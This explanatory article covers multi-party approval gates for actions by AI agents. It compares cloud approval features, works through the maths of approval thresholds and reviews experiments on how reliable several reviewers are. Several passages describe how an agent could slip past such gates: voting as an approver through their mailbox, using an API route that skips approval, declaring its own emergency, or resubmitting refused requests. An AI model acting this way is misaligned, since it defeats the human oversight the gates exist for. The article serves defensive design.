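However, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only a few operations, in two services. In AWS Backup, a team can control access to locked-away backups from a separate recovery account, for use when attackers may have taken over the main one. In Payment Cryptography, which handles the keys that protect card payments, customers have been able to require approval since April 2026 for importing a root certificate, on which trust in later key exchanges depends (AWS, 2026). The list also includes detaching the approval team from either service, so an administrator can't quietly remove the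 control first. It doesn't include deleting ordinary files, disks or logs, so the company in the example would have to build its own gate for those or buy one elsewhere.

Approvers receive an email and open a web portal that shows who made the request, when, and from which account, along with the requested operation and the requester's comments. If the requester is an agent, those comments are the agent's own argument for the action, so approvers should check them against another source.

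Microsoft's Azure cloud protects backups with a separate object called a Resource Guard. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* explains that an administrator needs permission on both the guard and the backup vault to carry out a critical operation on the vault. Critical operations include stopping a backup and deleting its data, and shortening the period in which deleted backups can be recovered. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* says that the vault's administrator makes the request and the guard's owner approves it, so there is one approver besides the requester.

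The owner of the guard approves access to it, whereas EP-QUORUM's reviewers approve one exact command. In Microsoft's *Generally Available*, the backup administrator has to obtain a role on the guard before performing protected operations. While the role lasts, the administrator could presumably perform protected operations other than the one the owner had in mind, and so could an agent working through the administrator's account. Microsoft reduces this risk by recommending a narrower role with start and end dates. Microsoft (2022) also says the security administrator should make sure the privileges end once the work is done.

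Google Workspace, Google's email and office software, can require one administrator to approve certain changes that another initiates. When Google (2024) announced the feature in April, it covered sign-in settings such as two-step verification and account recovery. In August, Google (2024) added changes to domain-wide delegation, which lets an application act on behalf of users across an organisation. The feature is off by default and available only to organisations with at least two "super admin" accounts, the most powerful kind.

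Google later extended the feature to exports from Vault, its tool for keeping and retrieving records for legal purposes. But Google (2025) says that exports through the API, the interface that programs use, will not require approval. Agents often work through APIs, so an agent with API access could export someone's email without the second administrator's approval that a person using the administrator's web page would need.

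GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a coding agent that submits each change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project. When GitHub launched the agent in May 2025, it said that the developer who asked for a change could not approve the pull request. Each project decides how many approvals it requires. The approval rule covers merging code, so it would not stop an agent with a password to the live database from changing the data there.

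| Product | What it covers | Approvals required | Can requesters approve their own requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS multi-party approval | Access to locked-away backups; importing root certificates for payment keys | At least 2, from a team of 3 to 20 | AWS advises against giving one person both roles |
| Azure multi-user authorization | Operations that weaken or delete backups | 1 | Not if the company keeps the two roles apart |
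| Google Workspace multi-party approval | Sign-in settings, domain-wide delegation, Vault exports from the web page | 1 | No, but one person may hold two accounts |
| GitHub's coding agent (rules at launch, 2025) | Merging the agent's code | Each project decides | No, and the developer who asked for the change can't approve it either |

### Agents and users who approve their own requests

Products differ in how firmly they enforce the entries in the table's last column. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends, as good security practice, that each user be only one of requester, administrator or approver. If a company ignored that advice and the requester could vote, a threshold of two would need only one other person. On Azure, the separation depends on the set-up, because an administrator who controls both the vault and the guard can approve anything. Microsoft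 tells companies to ensure that the backup administrator does not have "Contributor" permissions on the guard, and suggests placing the guard in a different directory for the greatest isolation.

Other products build the ban in. In the approval system of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, the person who initiates a request can never approve it, according to Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance*. This works well when people make the requests, but agents complicate it because software recognises the initiator by account. If the operations agent has its own account, the ban does not stop the engineer who gave it the task from approving the request. If the agent uses the engineer's account, the ban excludes them both, unless the engineer has a second account.

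GitHub's rule handles this better than the others because it also excludes the person behind the agent's request. A company using EP-QUORUM could get the same result by recording who assigned each task and leaving that person off the list of approvers for it. This is easy when an engineer types a request but harder when the agent acts on a year-old standing instruction, in which case the company should probably exclude whoever is now responsible for the agent.

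An agent might also vote in a person's place. Many agents can operate their user's browser and read the user's email, and an approval portal is a web page that sends its invitations by email. In February 2026, AWS (2026) began to require a six-digit code from each approver, sent by email and valid for ten minutes. AWS added the code to stop identity administrators from resetting an approver's password and voting in that person's name. The code would not stop an agent that can read the approver's mailbox and has an open session in the portal. A key on a separate device that asks for a fingerprint, as in Schrock's design, is much harder for an agent to use.

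Who may review also depends on permissions. Since June 2025, Google has required reviewers to have the authority to perform the action themselves, which Google (2025) says is meant to keep out people with inadequate permissions. According to Google's current help page, *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, only super admins can request or review changes to two-step verification. Reviewers with these rights are likely to understand the setting, but each of their accounts is as valuable to a thief as the requester's. The rule would also exclude the records officer in the full-disk example, who has no rights over the disk but is the only reviewer who knows about the investigation.

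### Refusals, silence and absent reviewers

Under AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a request expires after 24 hours, and anyone who has not answered by then counts as having rejected it. Google allows three days. EP-QUORUM allows 15 minutes, starting from the first signature. A longer period gives reviewers in different time zones time to answer, but makes it more likely that the facts will change before the action runs. For example, if the records officer receives a legal hold on the second day of a three-day request, an approval from the first day is already out of date.

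A refusal can also come too late. AWS runs an operation as soon as it has enough approvals, so if a team of five needs three approvals, a fourth reviewer who spots a mistake ten minutes after the third approval can't vote it down. AWS doesn't email approvers about the result, so they have to look it up in the portal. For irreversible actions, a company could have its gate wait an hour after the last approval and tell every reviewer that the action is about to run.

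A signed refusal in Schrock's design closes only that request. An agent that still needs to free disk space may submit a new one, perhaps with a slightly different list of files, and different reviewers may answer it. The gate should show them any earlier refusals of similar requests. Otherwise, an agent that keeps asking will eventually get two reviewers to approve.

Approvers also leave, change jobs or stop reading the emails. AWS marks approvers as inactive if they have not responded in two or more sessions, or if the company has disabled their accounts. In March 2026 it introduced test requests, which let administrators check whether approvers can be reached before a real request depends on them (AWS, *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). A team must approve changes to its own membership. This stops an administrator from packing it with allies, but it also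 means that a team with too few active members can't vote to replace the missing ones.

To have the team restored, a company must ask AWS's support staff. According to AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025), the request should include details of the failed vote, the effect on the business and a new list of approvers. AWS then decides whether to restore the team, so an outside company makes that one decision in place of the quorum. A thief with convincing paperwork might try this route, so a company that builds its own approval gate needs to protect the procedure for replacing reviewers as carefully as the vote.

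### Emergency access

AWS advises against using multi-party approval for operations that have to run immediately, and NIST gives a similar warning where safety is at stake. A reader commenting on Microsoft's 2022 post asked how a single security administrator could handle approvals for a business that runs day and night. The simplest answer is a rota with enough reviewers on call, so that fewer actions are too urgent to wait for approval.

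For the remaining cases, an article from NHIMG, which publishes on the identities of machines and AI systems, recommends exceptions that expire, other controls to compensate for the missing approval, and a review afterward, rather than letting one person hold both roles permanently. The article is brief general guidance and reports no evidence that such reviews catch misuse.

The later review should be done by people who had no part in the decision. That excludes the person who invoked the exception and the person who gave the agent its task. The engineer's manager is also a poor choice if they were pressing for a quick fix. The natural candidates are the reviewers who would normally have voted. They need the exact description of the action that they would have seen beforehand, along with the reason for skipping the vote. The agent shouldn't be able to declare the emergency itself, because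 it could then avoid the vote whenever it judged a task to be urgent.

An emergency exception also works only if something remains to review, so it should cover moving logs but never deleting them. Suppose the disk fills up at 3 a.m. and the service is about to stop. The on-call engineer could let the agent move the logs to other storage, add disk space or shut down the program filling the disk, and the records officer could check and reverse any of these in the morning. If the engineer let the agent delete the logs, the evidence would be gone before the officer could review it.

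## How many approvals to require

An execution gate enforces whatever approval threshold the policy sets, so someone has to choose that number. Requiring more approvals makes it harder for a harmful action to get through, but it also lets one mistaken or absent reviewer block a harmless one.

### The chance that k of n reviewers approve

Suppose each of n reviewers approves a given request with probability p. Suppose too that they judge independently, so that among harmful requests, or among harmless ones, one reviewer's answer tells you nothing about another's. The chance that at least k of them approve is then

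P(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n reviewers, and each term in the sum is the chance that exactly j approve.

In an illustrative case, three reviewers decide independently, and each approves 10 per cent of harmful requests and refuses 5 per cent of harmless ones. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a harmful request is approved with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. A harmless request is approved with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.993, so the group wrongly refuses about 0.7 per cent of harmless requests.

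| Rule | Wrong approvals by the group | Wrong refusals by the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.010 | 0.098 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.001 | 0.143 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

Compared with one reviewer, 2-of-2 approval cuts wrong approvals to a tenth but nearly doubles wrong refusals, while 2-of-3 reduces both. The number of eligible reviewers also matters. Adding a third reviewer to a 2-of-2 panel while still requiring only two approvals nearly triples wrong approvals, because any two of the three can now wrongly approve an action.

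The idea behind the table goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to people who vote independently between two options, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach a correct majority decision 65 per cent of the time, and five do so 68 per cent of the time. If each voter's chance is below one half, the reverse is true, so a majority of three voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time is less likely to be right than any one of them.

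Condorcet's theorem is about majority votes, and a large panel that must be unanimous behaves differently. A panel of twenty of the reviewers in the table would almost never approve a harmful request, but it would also refuse 64 per cent of harmless ones.

### Weighing mistakes against reviewers' time

The table doesn't settle which rule is best, because that depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the same binomial formula for committees that accept or reject projects, and subtracted the cost of evaluation from the expected profit. For agent requests, the equivalent is to choose the k and n that make this sum smallest:

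expected cost per request = h × W × A + (1 − h) × V × F + n × t

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful. The group's rate of wrong approval is W, and its rate of wrong refusal is V. One wrong approval costs A, one wrong refusal costs F, and one reviewer's time costs t.

Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful. A wrong refusal costs $100, because an engineer has to free the disk space by hand, and a wrong approval costs $100,000. Each review costs $5 of the reviewer's time.

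| Rule | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Reviewers' time | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | $100.00 | $4.95 | $5 | $109.95 |
| 2-of-2 | $10.00 | $9.65 | $10 | $29.65 |
| 2-of-3 | $28.00 | $0.72 | $15 | $43.72 |
| 3-of-3 | $1.00 | $14.12 | $15 | $30.12 |
| 3-of-4 | $3.70 | $1.39 | $20 | $25.09 |
| 3-of-5 | $8.56 | $0.11 | $25 | $33.67 |
| Refuse everything | $0 | $99.00 | $0 | $99.00 |

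The 3-of-4 rule costs the least of any rule, whatever the number of reviewers. With these numbers, relying on a single reviewer costs the company more than banning the action. The 2-of-3 rule from the full-disk example costs more than 2-of-2, although it looked like the better compromise in the first table.

The reason is easier to see in odds. Since a wrong approval is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the company should run an action only when the odds that it is harmless are better than 1,000 to 1. Before any review, the odds are 99 to 1. Each approval multiplies them by 9.5, because reviewers approve harmless requests 9.5 times as often as harmful ones (0.95 against 0.10). Each refusal divides them by 18, because reviewers refuse harmful requests 18 times as often as harmless ones (0.90 against 0.05). One approval gives about 940 to 1, slightly below the threshold, and two give about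 8,900 to 1. Two approvals and one refusal give only 496 to 1, but the action still runs under a 2-of-3 rule. Three approvals and one refusal give about 4,700 to 1, which is above the threshold.

Sah and Stiglitz have an algebraic version of this test. For a committee of n, the best threshold is the smallest k for which

(p₁ / p₂)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂))ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ β

where p₁ and p₂ are a member's chances of approving a good and a bad project. β compares the expected loss from the bad projects with the expected gain from the good ones, if the committee accepted everything. In the example p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.10 and β is 1,000 / 99, or about 10.1. The best thresholds are then 2-of-2, 3-of-3, 3-of-4 and 4-of-5.

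They also prove that the best k rises as the committee grows, but by less than one for each new member. A simple majority is best when β is 1 and members make both kinds of error equally often. When β is higher and members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, as in the example, the committee should require more than half.

If each review takes more than about $7.30 of a reviewer's time, 2-of-2 becomes cheaper than 3-of-4. Opening the files and asking colleagues about investigations will easily cost more than that. Glancing at the request costs less, but a reviewer who does only that probably won't have a wrong-approval rate as low as 0.10.

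Asking reviewers one at a time can avoid some of these reviews. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a hierarchy if a project moves up to the next person only after the person below approves it. A two-level hierarchy accepts the same projects as a 2-of-2 committee, but the second person never sees the projects that the first rejects. This avoids many reviews when most projects are bad. In the example, about 94 per cent of requests pass the first reviewer, so the company would skip only about 6 second reviews in every 100 requests. It would skip more reviews under 3-of-4, because 86 per cent of harmless requests are approved by all of the first three reviewers and don't need a fourth review.

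In principle, enough reviewers could bring both kinds of error as close to zero as desired. Sah (1991) compares this to Moore and Shannon's engineering theorem, which shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts. Such a system needs an infinite number of parts, which in economic terms means an infinite cost.

### Reviewers who do not answer in time

The calculations so far assume that every reviewer answers. If each reviewer instead has a 0.8 probability of answering within the time limit, independently of the others, the same binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of them respond in time. That chance is 64 per cent for both reviewers on a 2-of-2 panel and about 90 per cent for at least two reviewers on a 2-of-3 panel.

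Silence now counts as a refusal, so a reviewer must both answer and approve. Each reviewer does so with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 for a harmless request and 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 for a harmful one. The table's totals use the same costs as before, except that reviewers who don't answer cost nothing.

| Rule | Enough reviewers respond | Harmless requests not approved | Harmful requests approved | Total per request |
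|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 64% | 0.422 | 0.006 | $56 |
| 2-of-3 | 90% | 0.145 | 0.018 | $45 |
| 3-of-3 | 51% | 0.561 | 0.001 | $68 |
| 3-of-4 | 82% | 0.245 | 0.002 | $42 |
| 3-of-5 | 94% | 0.093 | 0.005 | $34 |

The 3-of-5 rule now has the lowest total loss. Absences raise the number of reviewers needed (n) much more than the number of approvals required (k), because spare reviewers keep the process moving, while a lower threshold would let more harmful actions through. The totals count a late answer as being as bad as a wrong refusal. If the agent can ask again the next morning, the totals overstate the losses from small panels.

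Reviewers' availability is probably not independent either. Reviewers in one office are all asleep at 3 a.m., so five are no more available then than two. Spreading reviewers across time zones or a duty rota improves availability more than adding a sixth in the same office.

### Shared mistakes

Correlated errors make extra reviewers less useful. A simple way to allow for them is to suppose that in a share s of cases all the reviewers judge alike, so that the panel is only as good as one person, and that in the rest they judge independently. The group's wrong-approval rate is then

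s × (one reviewer's rate) + (1 − s) × (the independent group's rate)

If s is one half, the rate of wrong approvals under 2-of-3 rises from 0.028 to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064. Under 3-of-3 it rises from 0.001 to 0.051. Adding reviewers cannot bring it below 0.05, because in half of cases the extra reviewers repeat the first one's judgement.

If everyone answers, 2-of-2 becomes the cheapest rule, at about $72 per request. Adding a third reviewer and still requiring unanimity would lower wrong approvals from 0.055 to 0.051, which isn't worth the extra time and wrong refusals. If the two reviewers thought alike in a quarter of cases instead of half, wrong approvals would fall to 0.033. The company could try to achieve this by giving each reviewer a different source of information, such as the storage records for one and the list of open investigations for the other.

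Shared mistakes also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a request is harmless. With five reviewers and s at one half, five approvals raise the odds that the request is harmless from 99 to 1 to only about 1,700 to 1, while four approvals and one refusal raise them to about 45,000 to 1. The refusal is itself evidence of harm, but a split vote can occur only when the reviewers judged independently, so the four approvals count as separate pieces of evidence.

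*When Consensus Acquits* applies similar reasoning to courts. If someone may have captured the judges, a unanimous vote makes it hardest to tell a captured court from an honest one. The best rule may then acquit a defendant whom every judge wants to convict. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, as having such a rule. A company would rarely want to refuse an action because everyone approved it, and conspirators who knew of the rule could have one approver refuse. But when five people approve an unusual deletion within a minute, it seems sensible to spot-check the request before the gate runs it.

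For AI reviewers, He and Yu measure shared mistakes with a correlation coefficient. They write Fᵢ = 1 if reviewer i misjudges a request and Fᵢ = 0 otherwise, and calculate

ρᵢⱼ = Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) / √(Var(Fᵢ) × Var(Fⱼ))

over a set of requests with known answers. A value of 0 means that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same requests. In the model above, ρ between any two reviewers equals s.

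A group's performance depends on more than the value of ρ for each pair of reviewers. Three reviewers with wrong-approval rates of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair could have a 2-of-3 wrong-approval rate anywhere from 0.055 to 0.145, depending on how often all three err together. At the top of that range, the group does worse than a single reviewer. He and Yu recognise the problem and suggest that an organisation with only pairwise figures should plan for the worst pattern of errors consistent with those figures, but they leave that calculation for future work.

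They simulated stronger correlation by resampling their reviewers' votes with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method for linking random events. As the target correlation rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, wrong approvals rose from 0.1 to 0.8 to 8.4 per cent for their mixed panel, and from 4.9 to 13.6 to 21.0 per cent for a panel drawn from one model family. The mixed panel's low rate at 0.5 depends on the copula, under which errors tend to coincide without the whole panel's errors becoming fully linked in half of cases. The simulation tests the voting rule but provides little evidence of how correlated real reviewers are.

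### How the rule can change the votes

Every calculation above assumes that a reviewer's error rates stay the same whatever the voting rule. Sah and Stiglitz made the same simplification in 1988, although their 1986 paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, had argued that an organisation's structure influences the errors its members make. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out how this could happen on a jury that must be unanimous to convict. In their model, unanimity can produce many errors of both kinds, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

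Convicting in the model corresponds to approving on a panel that must be unanimous to approve, and convicting an innocent person corresponds to approving something that should have been refused. The model makes strong assumptions. Each juror privately receives a piece of evidence that points towards guilt or innocence and is right with a known probability. The jurors would all agree on the verdict if they knew the facts, and they vote at the same time without discussing the case. In the version below, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and each piece of evidence is right 70 per cent of the time.

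1. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If anyone else votes to acquit, the defendant goes free anyway.
2. A juror who cares only about the verdict should therefore vote as if everyone else had voted to convict.
3. Suppose there are six jurors and the other five follow their own evidence. A juror whose evidence points to innocence then has to set it against five pieces of evidence of guilt, and the odds of guilt are about 30 to 1.
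4. That juror should vote to convict. Since the same holds for each of the six, they can't all go on following their own evidence.
5. If they all voted to convict regardless, the votes would reveal nothing, and a juror with evidence of innocence would have good reason to follow it again.
6. The stable result, or equilibrium, lies in between. Jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict just often enough that five votes to convict exactly balance their own evidence.

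If they do so with probability s (a different quantity from the share of like judgements above) and the evidence is right with probability p, the balance for a jury of n is

((p + (1 − p)s) / ((1 − p) + ps))ⁿ⁻¹ = p / (1 − p)

This gives s = 0.31 for three jurors and 0.65 for six. A three-member jury then convicts 14 per cent of innocent defendants, and a six-member jury convicts 19 per cent. If all six jurors followed their own evidence, they would convict fewer than 1 in 1,000 innocent defendants. A later paper, *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, uses the name "Jury Paradox" for the result that, under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent person does not approach zero as the jury grows.

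These jurors sometimes vote against their evidence to correct for a rule that is too strict when both errors are equally bad. If all six followed their evidence, they would convict only 12 per cent of guilty defendants, compared with 52 per cent in the equilibrium. The best equilibrium that Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) describe in *Information Aggregation in Standing and Ad Hoc Committees* has two jurors who follow their evidence and others who always vote to convict. On a panel of six, four members would have no effect on the verdict, and adding more would not change it.

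Whether reviewers of agent actions face the same temptation depends on how the harm from a wrong approval compares with the harm from a wrong refusal. In the earlier example, an action should be approved only if the odds that it is safe are at least 1,000 to 1. On a 3-of-3 panel, a reviewer who finds a warning sign and assumes that the other two have approved puts the odds at 496 to 1, and should still refuse. On a 4-of-4 panel, the same reviewer puts them at about 4,700 to 1 and should approve despite the warning. Unanimity starts to distort votes once the panel is large enough to make the rule stricter than those harms justify. A rule that is too lax distorts votes toward refusal. For example, under 2-of-3, a reviewer's vote decides the outcome only when one colleague has approved and the other has refused, so even a reviewer who finds nothing wrong should refuse.

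The assumption that jurors don't talk matters most. Reviewers who want the same outcome could share their findings before voting, so they wouldn't have to infer each other's findings from a hypothetical vote. But discussion would make their judgments somewhat less independent, since one confident reviewer may persuade the rest.

### Laboratory tests

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first laboratory study of strategic voting under unanimity, published as *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They varied group size, the voting rule and whether members could talk before the vote. In the sessions without discussion, 48 Caltech students voted under a unanimity rule in groups of three or six. They saw evidence that was right 70 per cent of the time and earned a payment for each correct group decision.

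Ali and colleagues later repeated the test with other students, whose evidence was right 67 per cent of the time. Some groups stayed together for 30 decisions, like a board of directors, and others changed members after each decision. In some sessions, members voted one after another and could see the earlier votes. In total, 222 people took part, including the Caltech students.

| Voting | Group | Size | Convict votes against evidence of innocence: predicted | Observed | Innocent convicted: predicted | Observed |
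|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Changing | 3 | 31% | 36% | 14% | 19% |
| Simultaneous | Changing | 6 | 65% | 48% | 19% | 3% |
| Simultaneous | Fixed | 3 | 32% | 35% | 16% | 6% |
| Simultaneous | Fixed | 6 | 66% | 52% | 21% | 1% |
| One by one | Changing | 3 | 32% | 39% | 16% | 21% |
| One by one | Changing | 6 | 66% | 62% | 21% | 13% |
| One by one | Fixed | 3 | 32% | 44% | 16% | 22% |
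| One by one | Fixed | 6 | 66% | 50% | 21% | 13% |

People voted against their own evidence, and more often in larger groups, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts. But the six-person groups did so less than predicted, which was enough to reverse the model's main result. In these tests, the larger groups convicted fewer innocent defendants, as people usually expect under a strict rule. The six-person groups that voted simultaneously also convicted only 27 per cent of the guilty, about half the predicted rate.

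The binomial formula predicts that three people who always followed their evidence would unanimously convict an innocent defendant about 3 or 4 per cent of the time, but the groups of three did so between 6 and 22 per cent of the time. An organisation that puts the error rates of reviewers working alone into this formula could be badly overconfident in a unanimous panel.

Six-person groups convicted 13 per cent of the innocent when members saw earlier votes, against 1 to 3 per cent when they voted at the same time. Ali and colleagues think later voters may have copied earlier ones. They did not test the differences for statistical significance, and the sessions used different students and software, so the evidence is suggestive at best. It is still a reason to hide earlier approvals from each reviewer until they have answered, since this is easy to do. The chained signatures in Schrock's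 ordered mode prevent this because each reviewer signs a text that depends on the previous approval.

The students each had one clue, small stakes and no manager waiting for an answer, so their behavior may not match how human reviewers handle real requests.

### Compulsory roles and vetoes

Raising k still gives every reviewer's approval equal weight, but in the full-disk example only the records officer knows about the leak investigation. Suppose that in cases like this the storage engineer and the security analyst each approve the harmful deletion 90 per cent of the time, because they can't see anything wrong with it, and the officer approves it 5 per cent of the time. Each of the three refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests.

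| Rule | Harmful deletion approved | Harmless request refused | Enough reviewers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.819 | 0.007 | 90% |
| All 3 | 0.041 | 0.143 | 51% |
| Records officer and either colleague | 0.050 | 0.052 | 77% |

Making the officer's approval compulsory gives nearly as much protection as requiring unanimity, with about a third as many wrong refusals, but every decision then has to wait for one person. If a deputy with the same knowledge can stand in for the officer, enough people respond 92 per cent of the time.

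A veto protects the logs less well if the gate doesn't wait for the officer's answer. If the officer is absent 20 per cent of the time and the others are always present, the harmful deletion goes through in about 20 per cent of cases, compared with about 4 per cent when the officer's approval is compulsory.

The company could also let any refusal block the action without requiring everyone to answer. With the three interchangeable reviewers who each respond 80 per cent of the time, a plain 2-of-3 rule lets through 1.8 per cent of harmful requests. If a refusal from the third reviewer also blocks the action, that falls to 0.4 per cent, but the share of harmless requests that fail rises from 14.5 to 21.4 per cent. The expected cost falls from about $45 to $38. Two approvals are good evidence that a request is harmless when the third reviewer doesn't respond, but much weaker evidence when that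 reviewer refuses, and a plain threshold treats both cases the same.

Each additional veto holder can stop a harmless action by mistake, and if everyone has a veto and the gate waits for all of them, approval must be unanimous. He and Yu limit this risk in their AI panels by giving vetoes only to roles that are critical for the action, and only when the reviewer's calibrated confidence in its refusal is high enough. They also weight approvals by each reviewer's record and confidence, and the weighted sum has to reach a threshold that rises with the action's risk score. There is a good case for unequal weights, because an approval from a reviewer who passes 2 per cent of harmful requests multiplies the odds that the request is harmless by 47.5, while one from a reviewer who passes 10 per cent multiplies them by 9.5.

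When He and Yu removed the vetoes from their system, wrong approvals rose from 0.3 to 3.7 per cent, and wrong refusals fell from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent. Their test had 600 trials with unsafe changes and 1,250 with safe ones, so the vetoes stopped about 20 unsafe changes and blocked about 6 safe ones. If a wrong approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the vetoes are well worth having even when only 1 request in 100 is harmful. They call these comparisons preliminary, and they invented the scenarios themselves, with reviewer roles such as "backup and recovery" that match the hazards they planted, so a veto would help less against a danger that no role covers.

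### What an organisation would have to measure

To use these formulas, a company needs to know how often each reviewer wrongly approves or wrongly refuses a request, how often reviewers err on the same requests, how often they answer in time, and how long a review takes. It also needs to know what share of requests are harmful and how much harm each kind of mistake causes. Response times are easy to collect from the approval software, but error rates are much harder to collect.

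A panel's wrong-approval rate is hard to measure because harmful requests are rare and someone has to identify them. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, 1,000 requests contain about 10 harmful ones, too few to tell a wrong-approval rate of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a panel wrongly approves less than 1 per cent of harmful requests, a company would need to see about 300 harmful requests with no wrong approvals, which would take about 30,000 requests in ordinary use. Wrong refusals are more common but easy to miss, because nobody may learn that a blocked action would have been harmless.

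The practical alternative is to plant harmful requests that the gate will never run, and to record each reviewer's answer separately from the group's decision. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell the planted requests from real ones, and they should vote under the rule the company intends to use, since the laboratory results suggest that people vote differently when others vote too. Planted requests can't show how common real harmful requests are, so the company would still have to estimate that rate, h, from past incidents and try several values.

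No published account of an agent in everyday use appears to include these measurements. He and Yu come closest, having measured wrong approvals, wrong refusals, response times and computing costs for AI reviewers in a prototype. They estimated correlations from 100 calibration scenarios across three kinds of work, but only 30 of those scenarios were unsafe, which is very few for estimating how often several reviewers approve the same unsafe change. They did not measure error rates for human review, and they assumed the human review times they used for comparison (a median of 12 minutes, and 2 hours for the slowest 1 per cent).

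## Whether several human reviewers catch more than one

People often work less hard in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The formulas for choosing a threshold assume that reviewers don't do this. Psychologists have found that people pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly when others are doing it with them. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when a colleague is already doing the same job well. Both can easily be true of a panel of approvers.

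### Monitoring a machine with a partner

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant. An automatic system diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and proposed an action, such as lowering the temperature. While doing two other tasks, participants could check the diagnosis by opening two raw readings, or accept it unchecked. Some worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner in the next seat was monitoring the same system, and that only the pair's joint result would count.

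Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as many as people working alone did and had chosen independently which ones to check. Over the 48-minute session, people working alone began to check slightly more, while people with partners began to check slightly less.

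The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for pairs. The researchers could measure only how much people checked, because the automatic system never made a mistake.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a later pair of experiments on the same question, did include failures. People who had a partner and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when the partners' results were combined, the pairs did no better than one person. A third group also had partners but expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person.

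A fall of 25 per cent would undo most of the benefit in the earlier calculations. The reviewers in those examples each approve 10 per cent of harmful requests and catch the other 90 per cent. If being on a panel makes each reviewer catch a quarter fewer, each catches 67.5 per cent and wrongly approves 32.5 per cent.

| Rule | Wrong approvals at full effort | Wrong approvals if each panel member catches a quarter fewer |
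|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0.100 | 0.100 (no colleague to rely on) |
| 2-of-2 | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.248 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.001 | 0.034 |

Two reviewers who must both approve would then do slightly worse than one reviewer working alone. The 2-of-3 rule does worst because one attentive reviewer can't stop the action alone. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments used pairs of people who weren't approving an agent's commands. Larger panels could be worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, in which each added person makes the others about 15 per cent less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three are still more reliable than one operator, but larger crews eventually become less reliable.

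Approvers may have one advantage over the participants in the chemical plant, because an approver has to act before anything runs. In the plant, a diagnosis passed if nobody touched it for five seconds, so a lazy participant could do nothing. Requiring an action prevents approval by neglect, but clicking "approve" takes only slightly more effort than doing nothing.

### Reviewing one after another

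The partners in the chemical plant worked at the same time, but approvers usually answer at different times, and whether the second can see the first one's answer depends on the software. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested both arrangements with a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and tried not to mistake the letter F for it. They had to move a sharpening tool over each image to inspect it, so the experiment's software could record how much of the image they had inspected and for how long.

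In the first experiment, which analysed data from 60 people, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Neither inspector put in less effort than people who inspected alone. A single inspector found about 40 per cent of the targets and a pair found about 71 per cent, slightly more than expected from two people working independently. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6 for single inspectors.

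In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if a dependable colleague had become tired. The table gives the averages for only the nine targets in the last quarter.

| Inspector | Seconds per image | Targets found, out of 9 | False alarms in the whole session |
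|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First of two | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second of two, who saw marks | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors, but they did not do significantly less than people working alone. Pairs still found nearly twice as many targets as one person. These results are much more encouraging than those from the chemical plant.

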